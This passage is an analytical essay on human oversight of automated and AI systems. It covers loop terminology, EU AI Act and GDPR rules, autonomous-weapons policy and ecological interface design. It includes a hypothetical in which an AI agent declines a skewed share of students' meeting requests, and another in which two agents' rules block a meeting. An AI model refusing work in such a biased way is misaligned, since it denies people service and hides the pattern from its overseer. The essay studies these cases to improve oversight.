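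The out-of-the-loop problem takes its name from this kind of loop. A person with this problem has lost track of what the machine is doing, though she may still be at the controls with full authority to take over. In the later debate about weapons, "out of the loop" instead describes a weapon designed so that nobody has any part in its decisions.

### From steering to firing

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and sorts robotic weapons by the human's role. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, but a human operator oversees it and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input.

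Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it has a person on the loop whose supervision is too limited to matter. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but wrote that oversight would not be effective if the operator merely rubber-stamped each attack. But the US Defense Department's directive uses "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons, according to a briefing paper by Human Rights Watch (2013). A missile battery with an alert operator who could stop it would be autonomous under the directive, but not fully autonomous under Human Rights Watch's definition.

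In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Air Force Colonel Brandon Baker uses the terms differently again. He says the service needs to take the man out of the loop and put him on it, meaning that a pilot who now controls one aircraft would take charge of a fleet of small ones that largely fly themselves. A human would still make the decisions about airstrikes. Baker's pilot sounds a little like Simondon's coordinator because he deals with several machines, but Baker doesn't mention the pilot changing how they work together.

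### One label for many jobs

Outside the armed forces, "human in the loop" has spread to jobs that have little in common. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the examples of an annotator who labels training data for a learning system, which repeatedly sends her the examples it is least certain about, and a manager who could in theory override a program's hiring recommendation. The system cannot get its labels without the annotator, whereas the manager may never do anything.

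Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort out some of this variety with computability theory, the study of what computers can work out in principle. They treat the person as an "oracle", an outside source that a machine can consult, and distinguish three arrangements:

- The machine always reaches an answer by itself, and the person merely monitors it.
- The machine does its work and then puts one question to the person, whose answer settles the result.
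- The machine consults the person as often as necessary, and later questions can depend on her earlier answers.

In the first arrangement, a rail controller watches the trains move on a screen. In the second, she approves or rejects a finished plan. In the third, she tells the software as it works which train is carrying medical supplies and which platform is closed. Chiodo and colleagues find that the legal status and safety of such arrangements vary greatly, so a company commits itself to little by promising "a human in the loop".

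### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define the terms by the person's causal role instead of her place. If the process could not produce a decision without her, she is in the loop, and they compare her to a gate. If the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them, she is on the loop, and they compare her to a switch. Someone on the loop can also intervene in the process itself, for instance by changing the software or the way an organization arranges the work.

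The hiring manager is a gate if no candidate gets an offer until she signs, even if she signs everything unread. She is a switch if the offers go out on Friday unless she objects. These arrangements correspond to adjacent levels on Sheridan's scale, 5 and 6, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind. If the manager falls ill, offers stop under the first arrangement but still go out under the second.

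If a manager watches carefully all week and rightly leaves every offer alone, the same offers go out as if she had been asleep. Baum and Laux accept this, but still value her watching because she would have stopped a bad offer. Their definitions therefore don't show how well anyone does the job. Human Rights Watch classifies weapons partly by the quality of supervision, so weak enough supervision puts a weapon in a different class. Baum and Laux treat effective oversight as a further requirement, which a person on the loop might not meet.

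### One car, three roles

Someone on the loop is involved synchronously if she watches the system as it runs and can step in at once. Her involvement is asynchronous if she reviews decisions afterwards, perhaps from daily logs, and changes how the system will behave in future. A delayed review is still synchronous if she can stop a decision before it takes effect, as when a company holds back a week's decisions until after a Friday review.

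In anticipatory involvement, a person sets limits, permissions or other parameters before the system acts, and can revise them after seeing the results. Baum and Laux think this may still work for AI agents that act too fast or on too large a scale for anyone to follow each decision.

Their example of an automated car shows how one person can have several of these roles:

| Part of the driving | What the car does | What the person does | Her role |
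|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | Waits for confirmation | Confirms or refuses | In the loop |
| Choosing a route | Picks a way around traffic | Overrides it if she wants to | On the loop, synchronous |
| Emergency braking | Brakes too fast for anyone to correct | Adjusts the brake settings beforehand | On the loop, anticipatory |

There is no single answer to whether this car has a human in the loop, because it depends on which process one means.

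Baum and Laux warn about giving both roles to one person. Someone in the loop is part of the process, so if she also oversees it, she has to judge work that is partly her own. They expect this to create conflicts of interest and increase the risk of automation bias. They suggest having someone else review the overall pattern of decisions, or designing the system to show where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark, but they concede that neither removes the tension.

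They also acknowledge that taking part in the process keeps a person engaged and familiar with it. Bainbridge had suggested leaving operators in control, with the computer as support, for much the same reason. The arrangement that best preserves an operator's skill may therefore make her judgment less independent.

A person can lose independence from a system even if she only oversees it. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who can override an early-warning system in intensive care, but has worked with it for so long that it has changed her idea of what a patient in danger looks like. Even when she overrules it, she relies partly on what she learned from it. They think such cases are probably rare. But Simondon's coordinator may be at particular risk, because she has to learn what each machine responds to before she can interpret it to the others.

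### Neither gate nor switch

A rail controller may be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others during a single shift. She is in the loop if the software needs her approval before holding a freight train, and on the loop if it holds the train unless she objects. A controller who did nothing else would be an overseer. Neither term describes what Simondon's coordinator contributes, which is to make it possible for the machines to work together.

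If she devises a way for her railway's signals to pass trains to a neighbouring railway with different equipment, thousands of trains can cross the border without her approval, so she is not a gate. She is not a switch either, because a switch changes a process that already runs by default, and no train could cross before her work.

If the whole joint railway counted as the process, the coordinator would still be a gate, since the railway would make no decisions if she had never connected the signals. But the electrician who wired the signal box and the minister who signed the border agreement would then also be in the loop for every train, and the term would no longer distinguish anyone. Baum and Laux avoid this by limiting their definitions to involvement while a system is operating. This excludes the electrician and the minister, but also the coordinator's original work connecting the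 signals.

Anticipatory involvement comes closest to what the coordinator does, because both set the conditions for later decisions. It fits best when she regulates a machine's margin of indeterminacy, as in Simondon's example of the two oscillators. A driver who adjusts her car's emergency brakes does something similar. The car may stop for a plastic bag if they are too sensitive, or fail to stop for a child if they are not sensitive enough.

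Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, work out what such involvement would require for AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages and requests an hour for the head of a research group. If she had to approve every action, the agent would be of little use. Instead, she gives it a "normative agenda" setting out its purposes, what it may do, what it should take into account, and when it must hand a matter back to her.

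Over one week, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, but a disproportionate number are students' requests for supervision. She discovers this only when she inspects the week's record, because no single refusal could have shown it, and she then revises the agenda.

Baum and colleagues build on Sheridan's account of what a supervisor does. They argue that a supervisor of AI agents should spend less effort on monitoring and more on planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Like Simondon's coordinator, she would then have work to do even when nothing breaks down. Their argument is philosophical, so we still don't know whether people would notice a pattern in a week's records. The vigilance experiments give some reason for doubt, although reading a record at one's own pace is easier than watching a screen.

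The agenda also differs from the coordinator's work in that it mainly narrows what one agent may do, whereas the link between the two railways lets their signals do something that neither system could do before. Suppose the research head's agent has to arrange a meeting with a colleague's agent, and each has instructions not to reveal free times until the other does. Both agents follow their agendas, so the meeting never takes place. Either person could relax her own rule, but to understand the problem she would have to look at both agendas, and she is responsible for only one.

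Baum and Laux's definition does not rule out a process with several machines, so one person could set limits for all of them. But she would still be on the loop, correcting a process that runs without her, whereas Simondon's ensemble needs its coordinator before there is a process to correct. Baum and colleagues report that other researchers call a similar role "human over the loop". Simondon would probably have objected to the word "over", because he put the coordinator among the machines.

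### Is the coordinator just a system designer?

An engineer might reply that someone who makes two machines work together is a system designer, and that the loop terms don't cover her because they concern machines in operation. Baum and Laux make the same distinction. They count a choice as design if nobody can revisit it during the system's life. They count it as anticipatory involvement only if it concerns a live process in a particular setting and the person can inspect the results and revise the choice.

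The engineer is right about much of what Simondon calls invention. If the trains keep crossing after the person who linked the two signalling systems takes another job, she was a designer, and comparing her to a conductor adds nothing.

Simondon's coordinator stays with the machines while they run, and can be coupled with several of them at once or one after another. Simondon compares this role to that of a conductor, who, unlike a composer, has to be there for the performance.

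Staying lets her learn things a designer could not have known. The neighbouring railway might update its software so that its trains report their positions every ten seconds instead of every two. Both systems still work as their makers intended, but the signals at the border start turning red for no apparent reason. Someone has to notice this, trace it to the slower reports and change the link. She is then revising a live process in a particular setting, which is more than design in Baum and Laux's sense. She is also checking a link she built herself, which is close to the double role they warn about. Simondon does not provide for anyone else to check her work.

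Whether she needs to be there permanently depends on how often such problems arise, which Simondon does not say. If the two railways change their equipment once every ten years, they can call the designer back each time. If one of them changes something every month, she will have to stay, and her job will be much closer to the one Simondon described.

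## What do law and policy require of a human overseer?

European law and American weapons policy both call for a human role in some automated systems. Organizations that run those systems therefore have less choice about keeping an overseer than a railway, which can decide for itself how long to keep a coordinator.

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law whose strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight* (Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica, 2026) lists the areas in which the Act treats systems as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. If a city buys software that recommends whether to grant housing benefit claims, and assigns a clerk to oversee it, the Act calls the company that makes the software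 the provider and the city the deployer.

### What must the overseer be able to do?

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, mostly concerns the provider. The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The clerk is there to catch the risks that all of these have missed. In the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, Johann Laux,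 who studies the law of oversight at Oxford, describes people in her position as sometimes the last line of defence.

The provider has to supply the system in a form that enables the overseer to do five things:

| What Article 14 lists | What it could mean for the clerk |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results | She knows that it handles lodgers badly, and notices when refusals double in a week |
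| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a refusal just because the software recommended it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 70 is not a 70 per cent chance of fraud |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | She grants a claim that the software would refuse |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | She stops the software, and her colleagues assess claims by hand |

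The provider only has to make these things possible, "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't require the clerk to catch any particular share of the errors, so she might approve everything even if the provider meets every item in the table. Baum and Laux read the duty more strictly, as requiring an overseer who is prepared to intervene and can do so effectively. The word "effectively" in the article's first paragraph supports their reading, but the article doesn't say how to measure effectiveness.

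The item on automation bias in Article 14 asks for awareness of the bias, which is easy to provide but probably does little. Earlier research found that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias, so a clerk who knows about it may still have it. Changing how she works might help more, for instance by having her record her own view of a claim before she sees the software's output. Article 14 allows this, because the provider can specify measures for the deployer to carry out as well as features to build into the system.

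Bainbridge saw that shutting down a chemical plant works well only if the process can stop simply and cheaply, and the stop button raises the same difficulty. If the clerk halts the housing software, claimants may miss rent payments while they wait. The halt is safe only if the city still employs people who can assess claims without the software, and Article 14 does not require the city to keep them.

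When a system identifies people remotely by their biometrics, for example by matching faces in a crowd, the article also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these two people are gates, while the clerk with her override is a switch. Because teams are also prone to automation bias, a second person helps most if she doesn't know what the first one concluded. Lawmakers can waive the rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can do great harm.

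As a deployer, the city also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the software as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties matter to the clerk because some of what she notices, such as a doubling of refusals, calls for a decision that her employer has to make.

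### When do the European rules apply?

No provider or deployer has to comply with Article 14 yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as the housing software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

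The amendment reduced the reach of Article 14 without changing its wording. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The Commission can also limit Article 14 and several other duties for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection. It has until August 2027 to specify the cases.

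Machinery now falls outside Article 14. The Commission must add requirements that reflect those in the Act to the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Cars, trains and aircraft were already under a similar arrangement. The machines that human-factors researchers have studied longest will therefore get their oversight rules from other laws. Those rules might suit the machines better if the people drafting them know the research.

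The amendment also weakened a general duty to educate staff. The original Act required organizations to ensure that employees who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Organizations must now take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The clerk's employer must still give her the training she needs as an overseer, but it has a weaker duty to train her colleagues, who also read the software's recommendations.

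### The GDPR and the credit score

An older European rule already applies to the housing office. *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of housing benefit clearly does. The right has exceptions for some contracts, for decisions that a law authorizes, and for people who have given explicit consent. When an organization relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can at least ask for a human to intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

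Under Article 22, a person must normally take part before a decision is issued, which is why, as Baum and Laux note, many readers think it requires a human in the loop. Under the exceptions, a person may become involved only afterwards, when the claimant complains.

The obvious way around the rule is to have an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. If the score was only preparation for the lender's decision, Article 22 did not apply to SCHUFA, even though the score might determine that decision. The court, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned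 that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, since a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases".

The judgment also strengthened the rule. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the article protects people even if they don't know about it or invoke it.

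The court looked at what usually happened to applicants with poor scores, which is more informative than a bank's description of its procedures. But outcomes alone can't show whether a loan officer is thinking. If the score is very accurate, a careful officer will follow it almost every time, as will an officer who never reads the file. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find out whether the officer had information of her own, time to use it and permission to disagree. British law now addresses this problem by defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", wording that Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions* reproduces. In principle, rubber-stamping a decision doesn't count as meaningful involvement, but regulators and courts still have to decide what "meaningful" means.

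### Judgment and control over weapons

The word "meaningful" was already contested in the debate about autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use.

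American officials have explained that the appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control. For example, a ship's defensive gun fires at incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot. A commander who switches it on, knowing what it will fire at and what else is in the area, has exercised judgment over the use of force. This flexibility is sensible for such a gun, but it also makes the standard hard to breach, because the department that builds the weapon decides what is appropriate.

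In 2013, a year after Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a British organization named Article 36 (after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons) began to argue for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, a standard meant to rule some weapons out. It started from two cases that it thought nobody should accept: a machine that applied force with no human control, and a person who pressed a fire button whenever a computer prompted him, without understanding what was happening. Diplomats adopted the phrase at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, partly because states that disagreed on most other points could each interpret it as they liked.

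The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to give it a definite one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which they published in 2018. They borrowed from a theory of moral responsibility on which people control what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and the way they decide is their own. They turned this into two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
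- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and recognizes that others may rightly hold her responsible for them.

Suppose the city's rules say that a tenant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital should still get her benefit. If the housing software cannot take illness into account, it fails the tracking condition, however alert the clerk is. It may also fail the tracing condition, even with many people involved, if the programmers understand the software but know nothing about how the city uses it, and the clerk knows the claimants but not the software.

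Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system while it runs, which is the main difference from Article 14. They therefore don't rely on the kind of attention that people find hardest to sustain. But the conditions are vague about whose reasons count, so a designer who follows Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account must decide that herself. The city wants to save money, the tenant wants to keep her home and the landlord wants his rent, and software that tracks one of these reasons closely may ignore the others.

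### Can people do what the rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued from the evidence that people mostly lack the abilities the policies rely on. He thought the policies were worse than useless, because promising that a person will check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and gives the agency someone to blame when the algorithm does harm.

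Laux, who is more hopeful about oversight, supports part of this. He says in the podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear there is a human in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if that human isn't effective. A housing office that tells applicants a clerk oversees its AI system might therefore get fewer complaints about the same number of wrong refusals.

Green proposed that a government agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. The proposal rightly puts the burden on the agency that wants the software. But it would be slow, and some agencies would produce the paperwork without the evidence.

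Santuber and colleagues go further than Green, drawing partly on Simondon. They call human oversight an institutionalized fiction and argue that it is technically impossible, because AI systems work on strings of values that no human eye can read, and the pictures on the overseer's screen only seem to show what the system is doing. Yet they acknowledge studies in which people identified automated systems' mistakes. Their argument is too broad, because an overseer can find some mistakes without seeing those values. The clerk can discover that the software has mistaken a lodger for a tenant by reading the tenancy agreement. More often, her problem is that she has four minutes for each claim.

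Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues more narrowly that people who work with decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the software's advice least when it would help them most. The clerk might feel certain about a claim from a single tenant with a steady wage and overrule the software, having missed an awkward rule about backdated pay that the software applied correctly. Himmelreich argues that people who know they have this weakness should commit in advance to defer to the AI system, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens. If they don't, he holds that others may make the commitment for them.

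This fits the finding that adding a person to a more accurate system tends to make the result worse. But somebody has to know that the software is still better at a particular kind of claim. If the rule on backdated pay changes in April and the software doesn't, a clerk who has committed to defer will pass on every mistake. The city would need someone to choose which claims the commitment covers, check the results, and end the commitment when circumstances change. Himmelreich's proposal therefore moves oversight from single cases to the policy behind them. It could also conflict with the GDPR, since a clerk who always defers leaves the decision to the software.

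In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator nearest to an accident to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame. In the podcast, Laux gives the example of two Boeing crashes. People blamed the pilots until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down and the pilots had no chance.

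Aviation has professional investigators who can correct this kind of mistake. If the housing software wrongly refuses a thousand families, anyone who checks the records may first find the clerk's name under each refusal. The AI Act gives her some protection by placing its duties on the provider and the city, but it doesn't stop the city from disciplining her. A fair employer would hold her responsible only for errors she had the time, information and authority to correct.

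### Making oversight work

Sarah Sterz and colleagues turned these requirements into a definition in their 2024 paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argued that an overseer is effective only if she has enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The clerk lacks causal power if a manager routinely reverses her overrides. She lacks access to the facts if she sees only a score and can't open the tenancy agreement. She may lack control over her own actions at the end of a ten-hour shift. Her intentions don't fit the role if she mainly wants to clear the queue, as she will if the city pays her by the number of claims she closes.

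These four conditions are a good reply to the claim that oversight is a fiction, because they give an inspector specific things to look for. They don't answer Green, who can accept all four and still say that few real overseers meet them. Testing that claim requires evidence from each workplace. The city could, for instance, put some claims with known errors into the clerk's queue along with correct ones, then count how many errors she catches and how many correct recommendations she overturns.

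Laux would like to see tests of this kind but doubts that many organizations will pay for them, since a checklist is cheaper. In his example, an employer gives the overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box to confirm that she has received her instructions. The standards meant to explain Article 14 will have to require either evidence that overseers received instructions or evidence that the instructions made a difference.

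In an earlier article, *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Laux proposed safeguards that don't depend on knowing how good each overseer is. Democracies limit officials' terms, divide their powers, require them to give reasons and let courts review their decisions, so that government doesn't have to rely on officials being wise or honest. Laux derived six principles from these practices: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited competences, accountability that people can enforce in court, and transparency. In the housing office, the clerk would write down why she refused a claim, a colleague would decide the serious cases with her, the claimant could appeal, and someone else would take over her post after a couple of years.

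This plan still works, to some degree, when the clerk is tired or biased. But Laux's principles are better at protecting the public from bad overseers than at helping to produce good ones. As Bainbridge's research shows, an overseer learns how a system behaves by working with it for a long time. A city that rotates its clerks to stop them growing complacent will therefore also lose the one who had learned that the software makes mistakes with lodgers.

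### One person, one system

These rules all describe the human role in a similar way. A system already works, or soon will, and the organization that uses it assigns a person to it. She can check what the system does, refuse to follow it and sometimes stop it. The American directive gives more of the role to the commander who decides whether to use the weapon, and the GDPR allows the person to become involved after the decision, but in each case one system and its mistakes define her job.

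Article 26 already requires the competence, training, authority and support that the clerk would need to do more than approve and refuse. A city that took "authority" seriously might let her send the software back to the provider with a list of the claims it handles badly. The amended AI Act also requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty concerns how the parts fit together, but it falls on companies and does not mention the overseer.

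It would not cover two complete systems from different providers. Suppose the city's tax department has its own software, which marks some residents as possible fraud cases, and its overseer treats each mark as a reason to look more closely. The housing software treats the same mark as a reason to refuse. Both overseers may be competent, trained and attentive, and each may find that her own system works as its provider promised. The SCHUFA judgment gives a refused tenant a good argument that the tax department's mark was itself a decision about her, since the housing office draws strongly on it. A court could then decide which department owes her an explanation, but someone who understands both systems would still have to change what the mark means when it passes from one to the other.

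## Did engineers reach the idea of a coordinator without Simondon?

A housing officer and a tax officer who agree on what a fraud mark should mean are doing a coordinator's work, even if no law assigns it to them. Human-factors researchers noticed this kind of work long before anyone regulated AI. From the 1980s, several groups stopped dividing tasks between person and machine, partly for reasons that critics of the ten levels of automation also gave. They began to design for the relation between person and machine instead.

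### Person and machine as one system

The psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods called their approach cognitive systems engineering. Their paper *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, reprinted from 1983) contrasts it with older research on people and machines, which dealt mainly with physical matters such as how far an operator can reach. The name has caused confusion. In a blog post quoted in *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017), Hollnagel says it could mean either engineering that takes psychology into account or the engineering of cognitive systems. He and Woods meant the second, and the system was a person and a machine together, which they called a joint cognitive system.

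In 1983 Hollnagel and Woods defined a cognitive system as one that pursues goals, uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its plans, and can look at a problem in more than one way. In their later books they judge a joint system by whether it keeps control, meaning that it reaches its goals and recovers from disturbances. Suppose a program predicts a conflict between two trains and the controller prevents it by phoning a driver. A level of automation describes who decided what, whereas Hollnagel and Woods would ask whether the controller and the program together kept the trains moving.

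In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker explain what goes wrong when designers treat people and machines separately. Designers who compare the two task by task assume that one can replace the other without changing anything else. This is true of parts that do not interact, such as the bulbs in two separate lamps. But a railway that replaces a signaller with software may also lose the person who used to phone the next station about a late train.

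Hollnagel and Dekker also use the standard mathematical definition of an automaton. It has a set of inputs, a set of internal states, a set of outputs and two rules:

- next state = λ(current state, input)
- output = δ(current state, input)

The rules cover only the inputs in the set. If a person does anything else, the machine may ignore it, or mistake it for a valid input and enter a state that nobody anticipated. A designer who wants the person and machine to work together reliably has to limit the person to the expected inputs, as a menu on a screen does, and so treats her as an automaton too. The two rules show why Simondon called a person a "rather dangerous" automaton, since anything she invents is an input they do not cover.

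Researchers study joint systems by observing people at work, asking them to think aloud and collecting their ratings. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* notes some overlap with ethnography, but says these researchers look at specific issues, often for a limited time, so that designers can use the results directly.

Hollnagel and Dekker describe one such study, which Cook and Woods published in 1996. A hospital's anaesthetic teams had new equipment for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine, but as it stood they could not use it to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians therefore plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called it up. The teams came to call this the "normal" screen, although the technicians had to rebuild it every time.

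The technicians come closer to Simondon's coordinator than anyone in the experiments on oversight. They worked among sensors, channels and screens, adjusting them to work together and to suit the operation. Simondon thought technical life consists largely of taking charge of relations like these, and the study of joint systems also begins with them. But the example doesn't show that a coordinator has to be permanent, because equipment that saved its settings might have removed most of the work.

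Simondon would also have objected to the term "joint cognitive system" because it describes people and machines in the same vocabulary, which was also his objection to cybernetics. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that the vocabulary is shared, and say that anyone who wants to keep something distinctly human in the description of the user has to apply it to the machine too. They call this a kind of forced anthropomorphism.

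### Displays for faults that nobody foresaw

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen came to study operators through his work on the reliability of equipment. In the 1960s his group at the Risø laboratory studied components of nuclear plants, then realized that it also had to study the people running the plants. It reviewed 29 serious nuclear incidents and 100 air transport accidents, and concluded that the errors behind them arose when operators met situations that designers had not foreseen, or could not have. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out a way to help operators in such situations.

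A designer cannot list the readings an operator will need for a fault nobody has thought of. But while a plant works properly, its variables obey fixed relations, and a fault breaks at least one of them. For a water tank, the relation is:

inflow − outflow = change in the amount stored

If 10 litres a minute flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the tank should gain 4 litres a minute. If it gains only 1, the other 3 are going somewhere else. The operator can see this even if no designer imagined a leak there, but only if the display shows all three quantities and how they should relate. Since nobody knows beforehand which relation will break, Vicente and Rasmussen want the display to show every relation that matters to the plant's goals. In another paper, they criticize the usual practice of giving each sensor its own indicator, which leaves the operator to work out the relations in her head.

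The operators at Three Mile Island judged how much water was in the reactor's cooling circuit from a single indicator, the level in a vessel called the pressurizer. This normally worked, but once the water in the circuit began to boil, the level no longer showed how much was left, and the operators believed there was plenty. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have let them see directly that the circuit had reached boiling conditions.

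To find all the relations that matter, a designer describes the same system at several levels, which Rasmussen called an abstraction hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for industrial processes. The right-hand column of this table applies them to the heating in a care home:

| Level | What it describes | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Keeping the rooms at twenty degrees |
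| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Heat from the boiler equals heat released, lost and stored |
| Generalized function | Basic functions | Heating, pumping and storing water |
| Physical function | The parts, what they can do and how they connect | The boiler's output, the pump's speed, which valves are open |
| Physical form | What the parts look like and where they are | The grey pump behind the laundry |

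Moving up a level shows why a function matters, and moving down shows how the system performs it. If the pump stops, the upper levels show that the rooms will go cold, and the lower ones show which pump to repair and where to find it. The operator can also ignore everything unconnected to the failed function. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies in which equipment repairers, programmers and nuclear operators started with broad functions and narrowed down to parts.

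Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, tested the idea on DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs. One display showed only the component settings and the variables the operator was supposed to control. The other added information from the higher levels of the hierarchy. Novices and experts in the theory of heat and fluid flow watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time as it worked normally, had a fault or behaved in a physically impossible way. They then had to diagnose what had happened and recall the final readings. They had no training in fault diagnosis and received no feedback.

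People diagnosed the plant better with the fuller display, but the benefit went mainly to the experts. Those who remembered the functional variables well also tended to diagnose well, whereas memory for the physical settings made no significant difference. The result fits Simondon's claim that a signal means nothing to a person without the technical culture to receive it. The fuller display helped people use their knowledge of physics but did not replace that knowledge. However, participants only had to watch the plant, not run it.

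*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes a later test of six licensed crews in a full simulator of their own type of nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning, who would later call for fewer artificial experiments, helped to run it. Each crew used computer versions of the old wall panels, an improved version of these, and ecological displays. Plant procedures covered the faults in three scenarios but not in the other three. Process experts decided beforehand what a good operator would do, and one of them scored the crews' turbine operators against this.

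The ecological displays helped operators markedly when they were monitoring the plant, before the first alarm, for events that no procedure covered. The displays made no difference to the other tasks, including dealing with such an event after the alarm. Lau and colleagues had expected a wider benefit. The finding is still valuable because human overseers find it so hard to notice an unforeseen fault early, but it is based on the performance of six operators.

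Vicente and Rasmussen themselves also acknowledge that ecological design works only as far as designers understand the system they are building. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014) reports that later projects in other fields led to several usability concerns. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes a display that shows the aircraft's steepest sustainable climb against the mountains ahead, so that a pilot can see whether she will clear them. Another display helps her plan her arrival time much further ahead. Most designs cover only one of these time spans, and nobody had yet combined them, although pilots and traffic controllers have to keep moving between them.

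Of all the engineers' work, ecological interface design comes closest to Simondon's demand for intelligible machines. An ecological display shows workers what happens between a machine's input and its output, which Simondon complained they never saw. But Vicente and Rasmussen were designing for highly trained people who work with one plant for years, whereas Simondon wanted every schoolchild to understand regulation.

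### Designing for a duet

An ecological display helps a person understand a machine but doesn't help the machine respond to her. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) address both in *Coactive Design*. They borrow the linguist Herbert Clark's observation that playing a duet differs from playing a solo, even if the notes are the same. Each player in a duet has to follow and influence the other, so a designer who gives a robot all the skills for its own part still has to make it possible for the robot and its human partner to do the same.

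Johnson and colleagues begin with how the two parties depend on each other. A blind person who needs a guide dog to find a safe path also needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Other help is useful but not necessary, such as a colleague's remark that it has started to rain. They suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle this optional help.

For each kind of help, the designer works out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other. Their simplest example is a robot built by Terrence Fong that sometimes could not tell whether it could drive over an obstacle. When this happened, it sent a person a picture and asked her. She had to be able to see the obstacle, rely on the robot to ask when it was unsure, and change what it did by answering. If she took too long, the robot decided for itself.

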